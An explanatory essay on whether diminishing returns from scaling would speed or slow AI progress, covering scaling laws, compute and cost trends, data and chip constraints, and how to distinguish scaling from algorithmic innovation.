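# Would diminishing returns from scaling help or hurt AI progress? Scaling and innovation compared

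## Scaling, innovation and the question of a slowdown

In artificial intelligence, scaling means improving a system by using a known method with more computing power, more data, or a larger model. Innovation means changing the method so that the same computing power gives better results, or so that the system can do things the old method could not have done at any feasible scale. Developers have relied heavily on scaling since about 2020, and its best-known products are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers disagree about what would happen if scaling began to produce smaller gains. Some expect AI progress to slow as well. Others think the success of scaling has drawn money and talent away from rival ideas, so progress would slow for a while and then become faster than before.

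### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long sequence of simple calculations whose outcome depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training sets the parameters, so programmers do not choose them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from over 100 experts, describes two main stages of training.

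In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet, and run it through the model. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters very slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Each adjustment has almost no effect on its own, but over trillions of tokens the parameters come to encode grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help predict the next token. A run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

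Researchers track pretraining with the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so lower is better. The loss is also called log-perplexity, and its exponential, perplexity, is the number of equally likely options that would leave a guesser just as unsure. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on the company's main test set, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.5.

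Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. Post-training turns it into a product. Developers first train the model on examples of the behaviour they want. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The reward can come from human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether a program passed its tests. Reinforcement learning also produces reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

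In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, sees most later techniques as ways of "harnessing" intelligence that pretraining has already produced. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models are used. Both can be right, since a developer can keep getting more out of a similar base model for some time.

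Each input to this process can grow. More parameters let a network hold more patterns, but every token then takes more calculation. More data give the network more to learn from, and every extra token again costs calculation. Compute, the total amount of calculation, ties the two together. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single addition or multiplication, and for pretraining they use a rule of thumb:

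training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and doubling both numbers quadruples the compute. Post-training and running the model take further compute, which grows with the number of attempts per task in reinforcement learning and the number of steps per answer. A developer that no longer found bigger pretraining runs worthwhile might therefore still have other uses for its compute.

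### How fast training compute is growing

Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. They calculate that if this trend held until 2030, developers could train with roughly 3,000 times more compute than now (five years of fivefold growth is a factor of 3,125). They also cite forecasts that compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. That is only three years of growth at the same rate, so it is safer to read the larger figure as an extrapolation than as a prediction.

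Newer figures show the same pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute updated in November 2026, shows that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. In a summary of its findings, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. Over five years, the low end compounds to about 1,000-fold growth and the high end to nearly 8,000-fold. The trend also predates the present boom. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more.

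Most of the growth in training compute still comes from higher spending. On the dashboard, compute grows 5-fold a year and training costs rise 3.5-fold. Dividing 5 by 3.5 leaves a factor of about 1.4 for cheaper computing, close to Epoch AI's finding that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Whether scaling can continue at this rate therefore depends largely on whether someone will keep paying the rising costs.

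Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute for a single frontier training run costs about $500 million, and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly triple its 2025 budget.

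Anthropic, the maker of Claude, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus lists $8.95 billion for the first half of that year. These totals combine the cost of making models with the cost of running them for customers, so they overstate what the company spends on making better ones. For 2025, Epoch AI cites press reports of $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for running them.

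### The question and two answers

If adding compute began to improve AI less than it does now, would progress over the following decade be slower, or would it recover through better ideas?

Diminishing returns would help AI progress if AI ended up further ahead than it would have been had scaling kept working as well as before, and hurt it if AI ended up behind. A few slow years at the start would not settle the question. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, and the best models' score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In a hypothetical case where diminishing returns halved that rate for three years, the best score would be 21 points below its previous path. If growth then returned to 14 points a year, the gap would remain. New ideas would have to raise the score by 17 points a year to close the gap over the next seven years,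 and by more than that to leave AI better off than if returns had never fallen.

Some people believe diminishing returns from scaling would help AI progress. They argue that scaling takes money, researchers and attention away from ideas that could carry AI further, a criticism that François Chollet, the designer of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, has made of language model developers. Weaker returns, they think, would free those resources and force researchers to rethink their approach, leading them to the ideas they had been missing.

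The other camp expects a decade of slower progress. It argues that scale has driven most of the progress so far, consistent with computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" that general methods using a lot of computation usually beat hand-designed ones. It also argues that new ideas need large experiments, so anything that weakens scaling also weakens the search for ideas.

The claim that scale is not enough is easily mistaken for the first answer. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that nobody will get to human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as announcing a return to "the age of research". Someone can agree with them that scale is not enough and still think that falling returns would be bad news, because the missing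 ideas might arrive sooner in a well-funded field.

Even if the returns to compute don't fall, its supply could slow scaling. The leading laboratories have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole, partly by taking a growing share of the total. Epoch AI points out that this cannot last, because once they hold most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as total production. It adds that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may cut their investments sharply if these fail to bring in revenue. Further gains would then depend more on better algorithms.

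The scenarios for 2030 that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up for the same report leave open the central question of whether better algorithms would arrive when they were needed. The scenario in which progress stalls lists both diminishing returns from larger runs and a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs as possible causes, but it doesn't address whether the first makes the second more or less likely. The OECD's historical parallels are mixed. Passenger aircraft got rapidly faster from 1930 to 1960, and then their speed levelled off at about 500 knots. DNA sequencing improved at an accelerating rate from 2000 to 2020 because new methods kept arriving.

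### What counts as progress

People who argue about AI progress often mean different things by it. The most common meaning is improvement in measured capability, or how well the best systems do on tests in areas such as mathematics, programming and science. The Epoch index measures this kind of progress, and "progress" without qualification has this meaning below.

A scientist may care more about understanding what intelligence is and why a given system has it. Capability can advance well ahead of that understanding. Pachocki describes pretraining as a simple process that is hard to interpret, and the Free Press Journal reports him admitting that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He expects more abilities to appear as log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, and says OpenAI does not know what they will be. Scientists may also want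 to know how people learn from so little. Transformer contrasts the 50 hours of supervised driving that Florida requires of a learner with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving system has covered. A company can sell rides without explaining how people learn so efficiently, but for a researcher who wants to know how minds work, that explanation may be the main goal. Such a researcher would count a decade of disappointing benchmark scores as a success if it produced a good theory of learning.

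Benefit to people is a separate measure, because it depends on what systems do outside the test, who adopts them and what they displace. In a November 2026 report listed in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office. None met its standard for an employee, including the top two on its capability index. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues more broadly, using data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI, that the tasks systems can handle in real research are much shorter than forecasts from benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening. This evidence comes from only three organizations, but Bengio and colleagues also find that pre-deployment tests often overstate practical usefulness. Even a system that works may take years to reach people. Medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings,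 for example, often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use them widely.

Whether diminishing returns would help or hurt AI progress could therefore depend on the sense of "progress". They might slow gains in capability, turn researchers toward understanding, and leave benefit largely unchanged for several years while hospitals and firms caught up with existing systems.

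### Whether returns are falling at all

None of this shows that returns are falling, and the news from late 2026 is mixed. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that Stanford's long-running study of AI finds that scaling is hitting limits. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyse the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) takes the figures as evidence for the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

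These figures show that OpenAI's pretraining has not stalled. It is harder to tell from them whether returns to scaling have held up, because they track loss over time and not against compute. A steep fall in loss could mean that each unit of compute still helps as much as before and OpenAI used far more of it, or that its researchers found better methods. OpenAI credits long-term investment in both research and compute, and to a lesser extent automation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR commentator who thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The slow years are just as ambiguous. The index of capability across the industry climbed steadily through 2025 while OpenAI's loss on its own code barely moved, so whether returns look poor can depend on the measure.

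Whether returns from scaling are diminishing is a separate question from whether diminishing returns would help AI progress. Someone who sees no sign of a slowdown may still think one would be good for the field. What is good for AI progress may also differ from what is good for the world. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures partly to propose limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they can better understand and monitor their systems. People who share that worry might be relieved by a decade in which scaling yielded less and nothing replaced it.

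## What "diminishing returns" means

The Stanford panel that sees scaling running into limits and the OpenAI researchers whose models' loss is falling faster than before may both be right. People use "diminishing returns" for at least five different claims:

1. Equal gains cost more and more. Each improvement takes several times as much compute as the last one of the same size, even when everything goes to plan.
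2. Results fall short of prediction. Developers forecast a model's loss with a scaling law, a formula fitted to smaller training runs, and the finished model turns out worse than the forecast.
3. Loss falls as predicted, but the models do not become correspondingly more useful.
4. The next gain is worth less than it costs.
5. Something runs out, such as data, chips, electricity or money.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a scaling law can hold exactly up to the point where a developer can no longer pay for the next training run, and a model can perform better than forecast and still be a bad investment.

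### Equal gains at multiplying cost

The first claim follows from the shape of the scaling laws. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes at OpenAI and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew. The curve is a power law, which means that error is proportional to compute raised to a fixed power:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

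Here C is training compute. Multiplying C by ten removes about 11% of the error, and another tenfold increase removes about 11% of what is left. To halve the error, a developer needs 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times as much.

Each tenfold increase in compute removes slightly less error than the one before, but requires ten times as much additional compute. Suppose a developer starts with one unit of compute and an error of 100. The first tenfold increase adds 9 units and removes 10.9 points of error, the second adds 90 units and removes 9.7 points, and the third adds 900 units and removes 8.6 points. A unit of compute added in the third step removes less than a hundredth as much error as one added in the first.

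Small changes in the exponent greatly change how much compute is needed. With an exponent of 0.093, halving the error takes about 1,700 times the compute instead of a million times. Part of the variation comes from what researchers count as error. Kaplan and colleagues' formula treats all of the loss as removable, but even a perfect model could not predict text with certainty, because a writer could often have continued in several ways. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind allowed for this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by fitting a law with a floor below which the loss cannot fall. In their fit, the error above the floor falls with an exponent of about 0.15 when a developer increases parameters and data together, so halving it takes roughly 100 times the compute.

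| Training compute | Error left, exponent 0.05 | Error left, exponent 0.093 | Error left, exponent 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 89 | 81 | 71 |
| 100 | 79 | 65 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 71 | 53 | 35 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 28 | 13 |

We can convert these multiples into time and money using the growth rates from Epoch AI's dashboard. If compute grows fivefold a year, training costs grow 3.5-fold, and a frontier run costs $500 million today, then halving the error with an exponent of 0.05 would take almost nine years, and the final run would cost about $24 trillion. With an exponent of 0.093, it would take under five years and the final run would cost about $165 billion. With 0.15, it would take about three years and the final run would cost about $18 billion. All three exponents give diminishing returns, but only the first makes halving the error plainly unaffordable.

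### Ord's argument and Gwern's answer

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in January 2025 that AI scales extremely badly. One of his examples is a chart that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1, which plots accuracy on a mathematics competition against compute. Accuracy rises steadily, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by a constant factor. In computer science, needing exponentially more resources for steady gains usually suggests a brute-force method. Ord sees the same pattern in OpenAI's earlier models. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each model was clearly better than the last, but people in most fields would hope for that from 70 times the resources.

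Ord then uses the scaling law to work out how the resources needed grow with accuracy. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, compute grows with the 20th power of accuracy, data with roughly the 11th and parameters with the 13th. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow as some fixed power of what they want from it, but in practice that power is rarely above three. According to Ord, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result without changing how fast the requirement grows. An innovation would have to lower the exponent to slow that growth.

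Ord allows that scaling may have been sensible, because developers had a lot of room to spend more and the value of an AI system might rise much faster than its accuracy, especially if it could eventually do a large share of human work. He also thinks the inefficiency of scaling may be a sign that better methods exist, because people reach general intelligence after reading far less text than the internet contains.

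The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, reserves the phrase for results that are worse than the known power laws predict. By that standard, Ord has described the laws working normally.

Gwern is right that the million-fold figure is not news, since anyone who read Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 could have worked it out. Another year of gains that take far more compute is therefore no evidence that scaling has stopped working. Ord's arithmetic still matters because it shows how much compute further gains require. If steady gains need compute to keep multiplying, progress from scaling will slow once compute stops multiplying, even if the scaling laws' predictions are all correct.

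Ord's measure of accuracy is easier to challenge. Developers don't particularly need to halve the loss. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear once log-perplexity falls only about a quarter below GPT-4's. If small reductions in loss greatly change what a model can do, Ord's 20th-power relationship between compute and accuracy is a poor guide to how much compute new abilities require.

### Falling short of the law

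To test a scaling law, a developer trains several small models, fits a curve to their losses and uses the curve to forecast the loss of a much larger run. The developer then compares the forecast with the result. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 and accurately forecast its final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Results fall short of the law if a larger run with the same method and suitable data ends with a higher loss than forecast.

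The best-known claim of a shortfall dates from November 2024. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next flagship model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI employees doubted that it was reliably better at coding. Bloomberg then reported that Google and Anthropic were also getting disappointing results from their newest models. Many commentators concluded that scaling had reached its limits.

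But the Orion report compared Orion's improvement with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and a scaling law predicts a smaller improvement when compute grows by a smaller factor. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, which with an exponent of 0.05 should remove about 19% of the error. If Orion used ten times as much as GPT-4, the same law would predict a reduction of only 11%. Orion may still have fallen short of that prediction, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell without knowing both the forecast loss and the actual loss.

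OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, priced far above its standard model, GPT-4o. Less than two months later, it announced it would withdraw the model from its service for software developers. By then, the company had found that additional compute was better used on reasoning models, whose results improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason before answering. The disappointment with Orion led OpenAI to change direction, but largely from one kind of scaling to another.

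Pretraining later recovered. In OpenAI's loss series, loss fell slowly during the years that include the Orion period, which fits the reports of disappointment. Loss has fallen much faster since then, which makes it hard to argue that pretraining reached a permanent limit in 2024, but does not show that the old law held all along. Testing that would require the compute behind each model and a forecast made before training, which OpenAI has not published for its recent models. No good public evidence shows that results are now falling short of the law, but outsiders cannot rule this out.

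### Better models that are not more useful

Users care about how useful a model is, which is only loosely related to its loss. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an older analysis of scaling that a fairly small improvement could "unlock" a valuable or risky capability. A programming assistant that goes from needing a correction in every file to needing one a week may change how a company works, even if its loss has barely moved. Loss can also fall because a model has become better at predicting details that no user cares about.

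Benchmarks measure something closer to what users want. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, and Epoch AI had found no slowing by September 2026. This is good evidence that capability has not stalled, but weaker evidence about returns to compute, because developers used far more compute each year. If compute grew fivefold a year and caused the whole increase, each additional point took about 12% more compute than the point before. Innovation caused some of the increase, so with compute alone each point must have required an even larger increase. We would expect a straight line on the index if equal gains kept requiring more compute and developers kept supplying it.

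Naam's data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. One of his measures is the length of the longest task AI can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the task would take a human. On OpenAI's internal work, that length grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied. Naam attributes the gap to how researchers build tests. They need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they tend to choose clear, self-contained ones, while real research is full of vague goals and incomplete information.

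Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, and Naam uses little from Anthropic because it has not released comparable figures. He also finds only that growth is slower than forecast, and it could still be fast. Still, the claim that usefulness trails measured capability has better support than the claim that models are falling short of their scaling laws. Extra compute might do little to close the gap between usefulness and measured capability. If models fail at real work because their training tasks are too tidy, a larger run on the same tasks could raise benchmark scores without fixing the failures.

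### Gains that cost more than they are worth

CSET's analysis illustrates how quickly the price of an improvement can rise. Raising the compute budget of a code-writing model from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. CSET projected about 80% for a $1 billion model and 90% for a $1 trillion model. The first 10 points cost an extra $90 million, the next 5 would cost another $900 million, and the last 10 would cost another $999 billion.

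Those projections are now a poor guide to what AI can do. Record pass rates were already higher when CSET published them, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. CSET also saw early signs that growth in training compute was slowing, but Epoch AI's later figures do not support this. The example still helps separate technical returns from financial ones. Whether the 5 points from 75% to 80% are worth $900 million depends on what the errors cost. A hobbyist might not notice the difference, while a company that pays thousands of programmers to fix faulty code could earn the money back.

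*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of five to ten a year, but that much of the progress at the frontier had required more expensive models. A customer who is happy with last year's performance therefore pays far less each year, while one who wants the best result available may pay more. This puts pressure on developers of frontier models, who have to recover the cost of training before rivals can offer the same performance cheaply.

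The panel behind the Stanford report of November 2026 finds that investment in data centres and chips has outgrown earlier booms, but that AI's economic effect is not yet visible in macroeconomic data or company returns. "AI is not yet paying its way," the panel writes, as quoted by Constantin. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a market overview in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, cites a report that OpenAI could burn through $45 billion in cash this year, about 80% more than it had forecast, although its expected revenue has risen to $35 billion.

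We can't judge from these totals whether the next gain is worth its cost. One more training run could be profitable for a company that is losing money overall because of past spending, or add too little to justify its cost at a profitable company. This is especially hard to judge for Anthropic, because only 27% of its computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving paid use, according to Világgazdaság. The other 73% covered training, research and free users, and much of that will pay off only if future models earn more than present ones. Returns may already be diminishing in the financial sense, but nobody can confirm it until those models have been on sale for some time.

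### Inputs that run out

The Stanford report is also the most prominent recent source for the claim that scaling is short of inputs. It comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), for which a new panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel for 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's 12 main conclusions. The first is that scaling produced the main advances of the past five years but is "running into data and compute constraints".

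The panel says developers are running short of new, high-quality data, which is a problem of supply. Its point about compute mixes supply with price, because it says compute for frontier models costs too much. Its remark about AI not covering its costs concerns financial returns across the economy. None of these findings means that models are doing worse than their scaling laws predict, so OpenAI's falling loss does not contradict them. The panel expects the frontier to move towards better algorithms, smaller models and more computing at the time of use, but it does not forecast a general slowdown. It concludes that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

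Arithmetic supports the worry about running out of data. A developer that increases parameters and tokens together needs about 2.2 times as many tokens for every fivefold increase in compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. If a developer trained on 30 trillion tokens this year and its compute grew fivefold each year, it would reach the central estimate in just under three years and the top of the interval only about a year and a half later.

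Running out of fresh text would not immediately stop pretraining. Developers can repeat good text, buy private collections, use images and video, or have models write new material. Reinforcement learning needs less human text because the model generates its own attempts. Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that data will not impose a hard limit before 2030. It seems safest to say that the supply of human text is becoming a real constraint on the old approach to pretraining, and that nobody has yet shown how much of it the substitutes can replace.

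Chips are plentiful by comparison, although the supply is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, gives Epoch AI's estimate that the total peak capacity of all AI chips sold so far, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If the stock of chips keeps growing at this rate and the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the share of the stock those runs use will almost double each year. Starting from 5% of the stock, the largest run would need all of it in less than five years.

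Capacity for running AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on the speed of connections between chips, grew faster, by a factor of 4.6. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow as well. Much of it came from Nvidia's move from the H200 chip to the GB300, which raised capacity per chip eightfold by Epoch AI's model. The next move, to the VR200, should raise it about 2.2-fold. These are theoretical capacities, and when Epoch AI tested the GB300 with a real model, it got about half the calculated throughput. A hardware slowdown would hurt the reasoning models as well as pretraining, since both depend on a growing supply of compute.

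Funding may tighten before chip supply does. AI-related borrowing passed $500 billion in 2026, according to Világgazdaság. The large technology companies that run cloud services and data centres borrowed $279 billion of that, more than two and a half times their total for all of 2025. Lenders have become choosier. Over three months, the extra interest they demand for default risk rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and by 1.78 points for Oracle. So far, capital has become more expensive, but the strongest companies can still get it.

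### Slowdowns that people choose

A pause can slow AI progress without changing the returns from scaling. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed slowing the development of the most advanced models for safety, and Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January. Világgazdaság suggests that shareholders might welcome the delay because it would reduce spending. Researchers can't learn from the delay what the training run would have achieved, and Anthropic could still get the gain by training later.

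Anyone measuring progress by date could easily confuse the two. If the Epoch index rose by only 7 points in 2027, observers might blame exhausted scaling when the cause was postponed runs. To find the cause, they would need to check how much compute developers had used and compare the results with what that much compute should have produced.

Regulation can also change which methods are attractive, depending on what it limits. A cap on training compute would favour developers who found ways to get more from the permitted amount. The kind of limit Pachocki proposes, based partly on perplexity, would apply whether a model reached the forbidden level through a new algorithm or more chips. Local opposition has an effect closer to a shortage. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. If such decisions spread, developers could find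 sites and electricity harder to obtain even if models kept improving with scale.

### When developers would have a reason to change method

The argument that diminishing returns would help AI progress assumes that developers would respond by looking for new ideas. The rising cost of equal gains is unlikely to make them do that by itself. Developers have known about it since 2020 and have responded by spending more, because the gains were predictable and they could afford larger budgets. The rising cost already gives them a reason to want efficiency improvements, but it won't give them a new reason next year.

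If a laboratory spent billions of dollars on a run and the result clearly missed the scaling law's forecast, however, the laboratory would have direct evidence against its recipe. It would probably check for bugs and bad data first, then try scaling something else, as OpenAI did after Orion. If that failed too, researchers would have a strong case for changing what models learn or how they learn it.

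If models passed tests but did worse than expected at real work, developers would have good reason to focus on narrower changes, such as collecting more realistic tasks, changing the rewards in reinforcement learning or building better tools around the model. Much of this would be ordinary product development, though some of it could lead to new concepts, for instance if the problem turned out to be that models cannot keep learning on the job.

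If the next gain stopped being worth its price, a company could stop training larger models and make the existing ones cheaper to run. This would encourage innovation, but only in cutting costs within the known method. Companies would look for a different method only if they expected its gains to be worth more than the savings.

The effect of a shortage depends on which resource is short. A shortage of good text gives developers a direct incentive to find methods that learn more from less data, which is where current models compare worst with people. A shortage of chips or electricity would favour methods that use less compute, but it would also leave researchers with less compute for testing them. The conflict between incentive and means is greatest when money is short, because a laboratory that can no longer afford its next training run has a strong reason to want cheaper methods but may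 have to dismiss the researchers working on them.

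## How to tell scaling from innovation

A laboratory that can't afford its next training run can save compute by rewriting its software to waste less of each chip's capacity, cleaning its training data, or switching to another kind of network. All three differ from simply buying more compute, but some are better examples than others of the new ideas that the two camps argue about. Researchers sort these changes by what the developer put in, how much compute the change saves, or what kind of change it is.

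The simplest way to tell scaling from innovation seems to be by inputs, where more of the same is scaling and a change of method is innovation, but a larger run usually needs both. GPT-3 counts as scaling because OpenAI made it mostly by building a much larger version of GPT-2. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) lists what tends to break when a run grows and the method stays the same: training becomes unstable, memory and bandwidth run out, or the run becomes too slow to be practical. Patel and Han think much of the research on model design has served to make larger amounts of compute usable at all.

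Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives the example of a company that runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical peak. It buys more chips, has trouble connecting them all, and drops to 40%. Its engineers then find a clever way back to 60%. They have made the run 1.5 times as fast, but an outsider sees only a company with more chips and the same 60%. Byrnes would count the whole gain as compute, because listing it as innovation too would count it twice. A commenter on his post collected figures that suggest companies often need a lot of invention just to keep this percentage steady as they add chips. Large training runs from 2019 to 2025 reached between 30% and 55% of peak, with no clear upward trend, while the number of chips went from one in the earliest example to 32,000 in the latest.

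### Compute-equivalent gain

The effect of a change is easier to measure. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain to measure improvements made after training. They looked for cases in which a small model with the improvement beat a larger model without it. If the larger model had taken five times as much compute to train, the improvement was worth at least a fivefold increase in training compute.

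More generally, suppose the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance. If the new method reaches the same level with C/f, its compute-equivalent gain is f. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, let the gain vary with compute, which makes it a function:

performance of the new method with C / f(C) = performance of the old method with C

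An innovation is scale-invariant if f(C) is the same number at every level of compute, and scale-dependent if it changes. In this invented example, method A always has a gain of 3, while method B's gain grows tenfold whenever compute grows 10,000-fold:

| Compute the old method needs (FLOP) | Compute A needs | Gain of A | Compute B needs | Gain of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ | 3 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 |
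| 10²² | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 3 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 20 |
| 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3 | 5 × 10²³ | 200 |

A laboratory that compared A and B at the smallest scale would choose A, but at the largest scale A needs about 67 times as much compute as B.

A steeper scaling law produces a gain like B's. If the old method's error falls as C^(−0.06) and the new method's as C^(−0.08), the gain grows as C^(1 − 0.06/0.08), or C^0.25. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows the difference on a chart of capability against compute, where a scale-invariant innovation shifts the whole line to the left and a scale-dependent one changes its slope.

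The measure counts calculations, so it misses changes that save time or memory without reducing the number of calculations. It can also give a different result for each benchmark. If the old method stops improving, the gain can't be calculated, because no amount of compute would let the old method catch up. The measure therefore can't quantify an innovation where it matters most, when it makes something possible for the first time.

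Those cases require judging whether a change is a new concept, which alters what a model learns or how it learns, or a better recipe, which gets more out of a known approach. No experiment settles this, and some of the most important changes are hard to classify.

### The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule

Nearly all large language models are Transformers, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Before that, leading language models were often LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time. A Transformer uses attention, a calculation in which each token draws directly on the tokens before it, so training can process a whole passage at once. This was both a change of method and a new concept, because it changed how models learn from text, although they still learned to predict the next token.

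The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at small sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the error above the floor down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. In their fits, the error falls with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. If those exponents hold at larger scales, the Transformer's gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Whether they hold is very uncertain, because nobody has trained a giant LSTM. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTM.

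The Chinchilla rule is much less like an invention. Kaplan and colleagues' fits implied that a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about 3.2 times, and they used this rule to train a model they named Chinchilla. Later researchers traced the error in the earlier fits to small test models, uncounted parameters, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

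Following the new rule is still scaling if judged by inputs, because the network, the training target and the ingredients stay the same and only their proportions change. It is a scale-dependent innovation if judged by effect. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP but about 3.4 at 10²², assuming that developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan's rule, which is uncertain for many models. Judged by kind, the rule is a better recipe for scaling, so it is hard to decide whether to credit "scaling" or "ideas" for the result.

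### Mixture-of-experts and filtered data

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so it can hold far more parameters without doing more calculation per token. Looking at inputs doesn't help much in telling whether this is scaling or innovation, because the developer adds parameters (scaling) by redesigning the network (innovation). The design is best seen as a better recipe because it keeps the usual training target, normally replaces just one part of a Transformer in language models, and uses an idea that dates back to at least 1991.

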